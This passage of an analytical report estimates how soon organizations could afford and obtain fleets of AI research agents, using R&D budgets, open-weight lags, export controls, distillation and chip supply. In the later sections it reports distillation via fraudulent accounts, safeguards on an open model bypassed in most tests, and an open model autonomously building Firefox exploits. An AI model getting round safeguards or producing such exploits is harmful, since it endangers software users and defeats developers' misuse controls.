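Johns Hopkins is the only university that could pay $600 million with 25% of its research budget. It spent $4.1 billion on research in fiscal 2024, including $2.55 billion at its Applied Physics Laboratory, which works mainly for the US government. The laboratory alone could just afford the fleet with 25% of its share.

Below Johns Hopkins, R&D budgets vary much less among US universities than among companies. The University of Pennsylvania ranked second with $2.17 billion, and Washington University in St. Louis ranked 30th with $1.24 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Thirty institutions reporting the largest R&D expenditures*. Those two budgets give an *α* of nearly 5. If each university spent 25% of its budget on agents, halving the price would raise the number able to pay from one to at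 least 30. An *α* measured for one kind of organization therefore can't be used for another. The exponent can also differ between countries, as *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2012) found for patents per applicant.

Universities also have much less freedom than companies to move money into agents. Of the $117.6 billion that US universities spent on research, $64.6 billion came from the federal government, generally for particular projects, and $30.2 billion came from the universities' own funds. Most of the work had nothing to do with AI. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* puts the universities' combined spending on computer and information science at $3.96 billion, so one example fleet would cost 15% of that amount.

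Johns Hopkins spent $303 million on computing research, about half the price of the fleet. If it spent a tenth of that on agents, it could afford the fleet once the price had fallen 20-fold. That would take 1.2 years at *d* = 13, 1.9 years at *d* = 5 and 2.6 years at *d* = 3.2. Most other universities would have to wait longer.

Many AI startups are missing from the corporate rankings, and a 10% limit makes little sense for them because computing can easily be their largest expense. AI companies received 53% of the $510 billion in venture capital funding in 2025, according to figures from the UN's intellectual property agency in Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026). That is about $270 billion, or 450 times the yearly cost of the fleet. The total does not show how many startups could pay, and the money is concentrated, since the number of deals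 fell for the fourth year in a row. Even so, a startup that raises a few billion dollars can afford the fleet sooner than all but the largest industrial companies.

### Who would want a fleet

Many of the companies in these counts have no obvious use for agents that do AI research. Of the 36 that could pay the full price at 10%, 15 are in computing or electronics (16 of 37 if Amazon is included). Most of the rest make cars or drugs. They may want agents that design batteries or analyze clinical trials, but that work is different from improving AI models.

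About a third of the 2,000 Scoreboard companies make computer hardware or software. If only these companies are counted, the price has to fall to about $12 million before 500 of them can pay it with 10% of their budgets. That takes 1.5 years at *d* = 13, 2.4 years at *d* = 5 and 3.4 years at *d* = 3.2. Leaving out the other two thirds therefore adds between six months and a little over a year.

The choice between 5%, 10% and 25% affects the date much less than it affects the number of companies that could pay now. Going from 10% to 25% has the same effect as a 2.5-fold price cut, so it brings the date forward by about seven months at *d* = 5, but it triples the number of companies that could pay now.

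All of these shares are substantial. At $300,000 per researcher, a $6 billion research budget could employ 20,000 people, but the fleet is sized for 1,000. The company would spend a tenth of its research budget on agents for a twentieth of its researchers. A company whose future depends on AI might do that, but others would probably buy a smaller fleet or wait.

### Who could staff one

The fleet is meant for a company with 1,000 researchers. Employing that many at $300,000 each takes a research budget of at least $300 million, and only about 700 companies on the curve have one that large. About 1,600 others could pay $6 million with a tenth of their budgets, but they would be buying agents for more researchers than they could employ.

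Researchers with the right skills are scarcer than budgets. If only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, as GovAI estimates, and each fleet needs 1,000 of them to supervise it, there are enough for only a few fleets at any price. That limit is too strict for agents doing routine engineering, which many other programmers could supervise, and it would loosen as agents came to need less supervision. Until then, a count based on money alone will be too high, and the error will grow as the price falls, because the companies added to the count will be smaller and smaller.

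### Sharing, renting and growing

Organizations that can't afford a fleet alone could share one. In a group of ten equal members, each pays a tenth of the price and gets a tenth of the agents' time. Each member could start using agents 0.9 years earlier at *d* = 13 and 1.4 years earlier at *d* = 5, which is how long the price would take to fall tenfold. At today's price, 36 companies could each buy a fleet alone, while a tenth of the Scoreboard companies' combined research budgets would pay for about 230 fleets.

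Rival companies would have trouble agreeing on what to research, so few are likely to pool their budgets like this. Governments could arrange it more easily. China's government controls 85 of the companies on the Scoreboard. Together, those 85 spent €58 billion on research, and one percent of that would pay for the fleet.

Cloud services may matter more than pooling, because customers who buy tokens don't have to commit to a full year. Running the fleet for a month costs $50 million at current prices. About 460 companies could pay that with a tenth of their yearly research budgets, if providers had enough capacity to sell. A month is too short for a research program, but it might be enough to reproduce a published method or adapt an open-weight model.

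Budgets are also growing. If they grow by a factor of *g* a year, *dg* replaces *d* in the formula. EY's *Global spending on research and development continues to grow* (2026) reports that the 500 biggest research spenders raised their budgets by 9.4% in 2025. At that rate, with *d* = 5 and *α* = 1, the time for the number of organizations to rise from five to 500 drops from 2.9 years to 2.7. Budget growth since 2023 would also raise the table's count of 36 companies to about 44.

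But the growth in research spending is concentrated among companies that can already pay. Spending rose 31% at Meta, 24% at Alphabet and 23% at Amazon, compared with about 5% at the leading European companies. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* also finds that research spending is becoming more concentrated, mainly because of the top five companies. This growth adds few new buyers, because the budgets of the companies still waiting for a lower price are growing slowly.

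### Adding the cost of experiments

All these counts include only the cost of the agents. After two years at *d* = 5, the agents cost $24 million a year, and about 830 companies could pay that with a tenth of their research budgets. Adding the small allowance for experiments raises the annual cost to $75 million, which about 320 companies could pay. With the large allowance, the cost is $330 million, and only about 75 companies could pay it.

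Companies that take AI research seriously would presumably spend more than a tenth of their budgets on agents and experiments together. If they spent 25%, about 190 could pay the $330 million. That is still less than a quarter of the number that could pay for the agents alone with 10% of their budgets.

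## Access to model weights and chips

About 36 companies could already cover the example fleet's annual cost of $600 million with a tenth of their research budgets. They also need a model as good as the ones OpenAI's researchers had in October 2026 and enough chips to run it. The developer of a closed model may not sell them access, and an equally good open-weight model may take months to appear.

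### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. If an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least *S*, then

lag = *D* − *T*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this to an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on November 4, 2026 with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No other open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other major open-weight models released since 2024 started out between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo, the best American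 open-weight model) behind.

The lag measures the age of the closed model that open-weight models have just matched, not how long the current leader will stay unmatched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June. It matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Past lags are therefore only a guide to how long an organization will wait for an open-weight equal of OpenAI's October agents.

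A lag estimated from a single model can also be badly wrong, because a small difference in score can change the estimate by months. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been just below GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than eight months. The confidence interval for its score runs from 148 to 159, so averages over many models are more reliable.

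Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so it has widened slightly.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily a single index can mislead about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. On Artificial Analysis's headline index, the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not trust this result and repeated the analysis on all 18 of the company's benchmarks and indexes. The average lag was nearly flat, at just under five months for the whole period. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but had grown moderately on most of the others. On December 3, 2026, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

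Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to following any fixed set of benchmarks for that long, because developers improve on a benchmark until nearly every model does well on it, and then people stop using it. The paper therefore divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and tests each era's models on its own benchmarks. It finds that the gap opens when a leading company makes an advance and closes as others work out how to copy it. Open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model in each era as they had in the previous one.

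Three eras are a small sample for inferring a trend, but the cycle matters for this estimate because agents that do most AI research by themselves would probably start a new era. The lag on that ability could then be longer than the average lag on existing abilities.

### Longer lags on longer tasks

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months on cybersecurity and by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, both longer than its general average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the lag on short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost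 seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cybersecurity.

AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also found that the overall gap was narrower than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. But a research agent's work is more like the long attacks than the short tasks, so six or seven months is a more cautious figure for the example fleet than four.

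Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic and puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizons. Mozilla reports that closed models double their horizon every 5.5 months, so the best of them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. However, METR's measurements are very noisy at the longest horizons. Open-weight models can do some demanding work alone. Stewart reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each and without human input.

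### What a public release leaves out

All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release. The developer's own researchers may have been using the model for months by then, and Raschka notes that the companies could have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer's staff use a model for three months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, outsiders are nine months behind the staff. The three months are an assumption, since developers rarely say when their staff start using a model.

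A late release can make the lag look shorter. If a developer holds back a finished model for an extra month, the open-weight model that matches it will appear to lag by a month less, even though the developer's own staff got access no later.

The weights are also only part of a research agent. A developer trains its agents in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading, and connects the agents to its own code, data and computing clusters. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. An outsider can run such a model but may struggle to train it further for unfamiliar research work.

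Reliability over long histories is another weakness. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. An agent that loses track of an earlier result may repeat an experiment or build on a mistake, even if it does well on short benchmarks.

In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Working for a larger company did not help, which Mozilla takes as a sign that the problem is tooling and not budget. Budget may also matter, though, because high infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint, from 27% of respondents. Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough.

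### Restrictions on closed models

A company that buys a closed model can avoid most of the open-weight lag if the developer and its government allow the sale, but that permission can change quickly. On June 2, 2026, a US executive order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days for advanced models before release, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

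Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). It restored them on July 1. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls because it applied to merely using a model. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so other companies can't easily tell what would trigger another.

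OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finalized a framework for such models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it does not cover open models.

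So far these measures have delayed buyers by weeks, which is short compared with the time prices take to fall. The delays may matter less than the risk that a company builds a research program around a closed model and could suddenly lose access to the model, especially if the company is outside the United States. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Chinese companies need open-weight or Chinese models whatever their budgets.

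### Efforts to stop distillation

Open-weight developers have kept the lag short partly by training on the outputs of closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, which are skills a research agent needs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

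Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the Chinese companies' progress depends in significant part on such copying. MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. So few exchanges can hardly explain most of DeepSeek's progress, though other copying may have gone undetected.

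*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the stronger safeguards Anthropic introduced in October include one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks developers may be able to stop direct collection fairly easily but will find it much harder to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the methods are becoming more sophisticated.

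The safeguards may work better alongside limits on chips. New US rules restrict Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, and the rules and safeguards together are delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

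A longer interval between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were just as close to the frontier at release. A model that is three months behind when it comes out is nine months behind six months later, and 15 months behind after a year without a successor. Other developers would probably fill some of the gap. Amazon's Ergo is only six months behind, and the rules on Chinese companies do not affect Amazon's access to chips.

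The later steps use three values for the delay in access, *L*, measured from when insiders start using a model. The low value is four months, which is Epoch AI's average lag, assuming no private use before release. The middle value is nine months, the sum of a six-month lag on long tasks and three months of private use. The high value is 15 months, which adds another six months for slower Chinese releases. An open-weight equivalent of OpenAI's October agents would arrive in February 2027, July 2027 or January 2028, respectively.

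### Who has the chips

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production. This memory takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as ordinary memory, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* notes that SK Hynix, the largest maker, had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output in advance. Shortages of advanced processor wafers and of the packaging that joins processor and memory can also delay production.

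Most AI chips are in a few countries and belong to a few companies. Stewart reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The market is more open than the ownership figures suggest, because these companies rent out many of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the capacity then in operation.

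It will be hard for China to fix its chip shortage with domestic production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Smuggled chips may already make up a third of China's total.

### How many fleets a year's chips could run

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total will also grow 2.5-fold, to 50 million by the end of 2026, an increase of 30 million in one year. That increase seems plausible, since Google's TPUs alone accounted for 2 million in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

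The example fleet needs 104 GB200 chips if its agents run on an open-weight model like Kimi K2.6. A GB200 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so that is 260 H100-equivalents. Agents on a model like Fable 5 need 32 to 63 times as much hardware. At $5 per GB200-hour, the two allowances for experiments, $100 million and $600 million a year, are enough to rent about 5,700 and 34,000 H100-equivalents.

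| What each organization runs | H100-equivalents each | Fleets from all of 2026's new chips | Fleets from a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight agents | 260 | 115,000 | 11,500 |
| Frontier agents | 8,300 to 16,400 | 1,800 to 3,600 | 180 to 360 |
| Open-weight agents and small experiments | 6,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Open-weight agents and large experiments | 34,500 | 870 | 87 |

Li and Bye forecast that the chips of 2025 through 2027 will run 30 to 60 million agents on Fable 5, which gives a rough check on the second row of the table. About a quarter of those chips arrive in 2026. A fleet uses half its capacity on average, so it needs room for about 2,600 agents. The 2026 chips would therefore support 3,000 to 6,000 fleets, which is within a factor of two of the table's figure.

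There are easily enough chips for hundreds of fleets of open-weight agents. Even in China, 1% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents there at the end of 2025 could run 77 fleets. But fewer than 100 organizations could run large experiments alongside their agents if a tenth of the new chips were available to outsiders.

### Would hundreds of buyers raise the rent?

Rents have already been rising. A one-year contract for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average price of an H100-hour falling from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then staying close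 to that level through March 2026.

Newer chips cost more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for a group of the newest chips, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the group now includes chips that nobody could rent in 2024. The $5 used for the example fleet is still a reasonable price.

Buyers of the example fleet would add little to this pressure, because a price that hundreds of companies can afford also limits how many chips each fleet can use. About 500 companies could afford the fleet once it costs $45 million a year. At $5 an hour each, $45 million rents about 1,030 GB200s for a year, so 500 fleets would use at most 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 2.6% of the 50 million. If other customers cut their use by 0.5% for every 1% increase in rent, rents would have to rise only about 5% to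 free enough chips.

Experiments have a similar limit. After two years, cheaper chips would cut the large allowance from $600 million to $306 million a year. Adding $24 million for the agents at *d* = 5 brings the total to $330 million, which only about 75 companies could pay with a tenth of their budgets. Together, these companies would need 2.6 million H100-equivalents, which would raise chip rents by about 10% even if the world had no more chips than at the end of 2026.

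A sudden rush for chips would be worse, since much of the world's capacity is under long contracts and new buyers must compete for the rest. The investor Tunguz found that the spot price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026, and that such jumps tended to coincide with major model releases. The releases may not have caused the jumps, but the first open-weight model that worked well as a research agent would give hundreds of organizations a reason to look for chips in the same week.

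If rents rose 40% for other reasons and sellers passed on the full increase, the price of the fleet would fall to any given level about 2.5 months later at *d* = 5. Prices for open-weight models can also go up. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold in August 2026.

### The corrected date

The starting date is the later of the affordability date and the access date, as long as the price falls while outsiders wait. AISI's tests suggest that it does. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, the model it had caught up with. That is a 2.5-fold saving in four months, slightly faster than 13-fold a year. V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Tasks that both models always solve are the easier ones, so the savings on research may be smaller.

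Waiting for chips doesn't have to add to the delay. Buyers in spring 2026 faced a wait of five or six months, so an organization that reserved chips when insiders started using the model would have them before the end of a nine-month wait for the weights.

For organizations that depend on open weights, the count stays at zero until the access date and then jumps to the number that can pay by then. These are the numbers of companies that could pay with a tenth of their research budgets on that day, using the same budgets as before:

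| Delay in access | *d* = 13 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 9 months | 280 | 150 | 100 |
| 15 months | 820 | 300 | 180 |

The 36 companies that can pay today only have to wait for access. The 500th company has to wait at least a year for the price to fall at any of the three values of *d*, so an access delay of four or nine months doesn't change when it can start. A 15-month delay changes only its start date at *d* = 13, from 12 months to 15.

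## Testing the method on capabilities that have already spread

One way to check these dates is to apply the same method to capabilities that have already spread. Three recent examples are GPT-4's general ability, the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 models, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Level | First reached | First price | After 12 months | After 24 months | Developers at that level |
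|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 per million tokens | $0.50 to $15 | $0.07 to $0.18 | 1 to 3 after a year, 4 to 10 after two |
| o1 (75% on GPQA Diamond) | December 2024 | 30 cents a question | about 0.4 cents | due in early 2027 | at least 4 by July 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | not on general sale | due in April 2027 | due in April 2028 | 2 at first, at least 3 by September 2026 |

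This test is only partly independent, because Epoch AI's 13-fold average includes prices from the first two cases. It also provides almost no evidence about the budget exponent, because nearly any company could afford one copy of GPT-4 or o1 from the start, whereas the example fleet amounts to about 1,300 agents running around the clock.

### GPT-4's level

Epoch AI's price data include four tests on which later models matched the original GPT-4: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), and Chatbot Arena (a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers).

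| Cheapest price per million tokens | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at *d* = 3.2 | $11.72 | $3.66 |
| Predicted at *d* = 5 | $7.50 | $1.50 |
| Predicted at *d* = 13 | $2.88 | $0.22 |
| Actual, MMLU | $15.00 | $0.18 |
| Actual, Chatbot Arena | $6.00 | $0.07 |
| Actual, GPQA Diamond | $0.50 | $0.12 |
| Actual, HumanEval | $0.50 | $0.10 |

After one year, all three predictions were too low for MMLU and much too high for GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. The cheap matches on those last two tests are not very convincing, though, because GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond was close to guessing, and a version of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had overtaken it on HumanEval by June 2023. After two years, the price declines were roughly similar across the four tests, at 14-fold to 23-fold a year. That is faster than any of the three values of *d* and well above the 5-fold to 10-fold range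 that Gundlach and colleagues give for later data.

Using data available in March 2023, a forecaster could have come close to predicting the two-year price. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU had fallen from $60 in November 2021 to $2, or about 14-fold a year. Applied to GPT-4, that rate predicts $2.68 after one year and 19 cents after two. The accuracy of the two-year forecast would have been partly luck, since the trend rested on three prices. The one-year forecast would have been wrong by a factor of more than five on three of the four tests, if MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval are the ones that count.

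The MMLU prices may explain why the first year was so hard to predict. For 14 months, OpenAI was the only developer in the data with a model that matched GPT-4 on that test, and the price of that performance fell from $37.50 to $7.50, or 4-fold a year. Ten days after the last cut, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched GPT-4 for $2.19. By February 2025, nine months later, the price was 18 cents, 42-fold lower than OpenAI's $7.50. Roodman found that prices usually fall fastest when a performance level is new, but here they fell slowly until a second developer reached it. Research agents could follow the same pattern if one company leads all others for a year.

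If the example fleet's price followed GPT-4's, the $600 million bill would fall to between $8 million and $240 million after one year. About 1,900 companies could pay the lower amount with a tenth of their research budgets, but only about 110 could pay the higher one. After two years, the bill would be $1.1 million to $2.9 million. The method is therefore much better for predicting what will be cheap in two years than in one.

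The number of developers also depends on the test. On MMLU, Anthropic, Google and Meta had joined OpenAI after two years. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic and Mistral had joined OpenAI after one year, and after two years there were at least ten developers, including Cohere, DeepSeek, Alibaba and an academic group led from Stanford.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. The earliest price for o1's score of 75% on GPQA Diamond is 30 cents a question, from the end of January 2025. About 18 months later, the price had fallen to 0.04 cents. The method predicts 0.64 cents for that date at *d* = 13 and 2.7 cents at *d* = 5, so even the lower prediction was about 15 times too high. The 12-month price in the table is interpolated, assuming a steady fall.

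Access also came quickly, as DeepSeek released the open-weight R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-mini. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes R1 as matching o1 at presumably a fraction of the development cost, although R1 scored a few points lower on GPQA Diamond.

By August 2025, at least 12 developers had reached o1-mini's 60% on that test, according to Epoch AI's data. Nine of them, including LG, Xiaomi and Tencent, had done so with a model small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had reached o1's 75% in the data. Others probably had too, because the data exclude open-weight models too large for one card.

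Epoch AI collected these data to measure how far a person with one such card would lag behind the frontier. It found a lag of 6 to 12 months for a card like Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The lag varies a lot depending on the score to be matched. A small model matched GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score after 13 months and o1-mini's after four. None had matched o1's by August 2025, though an LG model had come within a point in July. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

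The leading open-weight models have since become too large for a single gaming card. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so holding the model would take 16 cards. Smaller models have improved as well, and the best ones that fit on one card may still be within a year of the frontier. But the more recent estimates that open-weight models lag by four months are based on models that need far more hardware, so they don't apply to a person with a gaming computer.

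### Mythos Preview's hacking ability

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview for defensive work through an invitation-only program, which grew to about 200 vetted organizations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. On June 9, Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

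The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight match for Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that the two models have a comparable ability to build complete attacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Adding the three months of private use before the announcement assumed for the example fleet would make the delay about eight months, close to the middle value of nine.

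Other tests give different dates. SecureWorld reported that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had already matched Mythos at finding bugs, but AISI found that on short tasks it only matched the older Opus 4.6. Finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts even GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic does. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 resembled closed models from February 2026 on cyber and December 2025 overall, which put it four and six months behind. Epoch AI instead finds a longer lag on cyber than overall, so it is unclear which abilities spread first.

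There is no price series for this level yet, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives the full cost of GLM-5.3's successful attacks on six versions of Firefox. Once the setup was ready, each attack cost about $1,000 and took at most 48 hours. The whole project, including setup and early tests, cost more than $100,000, or more than $16,000 per success. Another $100,000 or so spent on Google Chrome produced no successes. If the failures are included, as they are in the cost per completed task, each success cost about $33,000.

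Someone with a working setup can attack the next version for $1,000, and that cost will probably fall with the price of tokens. A newcomer must also pay for the setup unless someone shares it, and much of that expense may be for skilled work that doesn't get cheaper as quickly.

### Building, running and using

Three counts are easy to confuse: how many organizations could build a model at some level, how many could run one, and how many used one for the purpose in question. Developer counts measure building, which can take very different amounts of work. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models by further training Alibaba's Qwen models, which is far easier than starting from scratch.

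Many more organizations could run a GPT-4-level model. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on MMLU in July 2024. Its parameters take 405 GB at 8 bits each, so they fit on one server with eight 80 GB chips. Cloutier and colleagues find that an open-weight model caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on their scale and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Thousands of companies could have hosted one of these models, but there is no reliable count of those that did, because nobody has to register after downloading weights.

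At first, only about 200 vetted organizations could run a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Now anyone with the hardware or an account at a hosting company can. Developers use safeguards to prevent misuse of such models, but GLM-5.3's did not work well. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle when it tested earlier open-weight models.

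The best evidence of use comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors have had incidents, and the NCSC largely attributes the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. Security researchers had already found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).

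The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but this doesn't show that attackers were using the model's most advanced abilities. The NCSC says the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no new capability. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, since attackers rarely reveal which model they used and investigations take time. Still, it is quite possible that many new actors are using AI for ordinary attacks and very few for difficult ones.

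Price is also not the only reason people don't use a capability. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that criminals had been slow to adopt AI because of restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change what already worked. Companies with working methods may likewise have little incentive to switch to research agents, so the counts of companies that could pay for a fleet are upper limits on the number that will run one.

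### Why research agents may spread differently

For short tasks, the record suggests that even *d* = 13 is too slow over two years. The access delay has also shrunk. An open-weight model took 13 months to match GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and 16 months on MMLU, close to the high value of 15 months used for the fleet. The reasoning and hacking cases took four or five months. But research agents differ from these cases, mostly in ways that suggest a slower spread.

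Research agents have to work for a long time. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. In a timed test by Z.ai, described by Baptista and Chen, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 completed 1.7 times as many tasks as GLM-5.3 in two hours and 1.9 times as many in six. If the gap keeps growing over days of research, a model that looks five months behind on short tests could be much further behind in practice.

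Long jobs may also get cheaper more slowly. In the simulated attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $85 on Opus 4.5, an older model that performed roughly as well. That is a 1.8-fold fall in almost seven months, or about 3-fold a year, close to the low value of *d*. This estimate rests on only two prices, and the real fall was faster if a cheaper closed model could have done as well, which is possible. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost only $1.19 a run but did not get as far in the attack.

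The Firefox result is another sign that the lowest cost estimates for the fleet may be too low. GLM-5.3 cost $1,000 for at most 48 hours, or at least $21 an hour, which is about 50 times the 40 cents estimated for an agent on Kimi K2.6. The $1,000 may have paid for several agents at once, and it includes the hosting company's markup. But if each of the fleet's 11.4 million agent-hours cost $21, the yearly bill would be about $240 million instead of $4.6 million.

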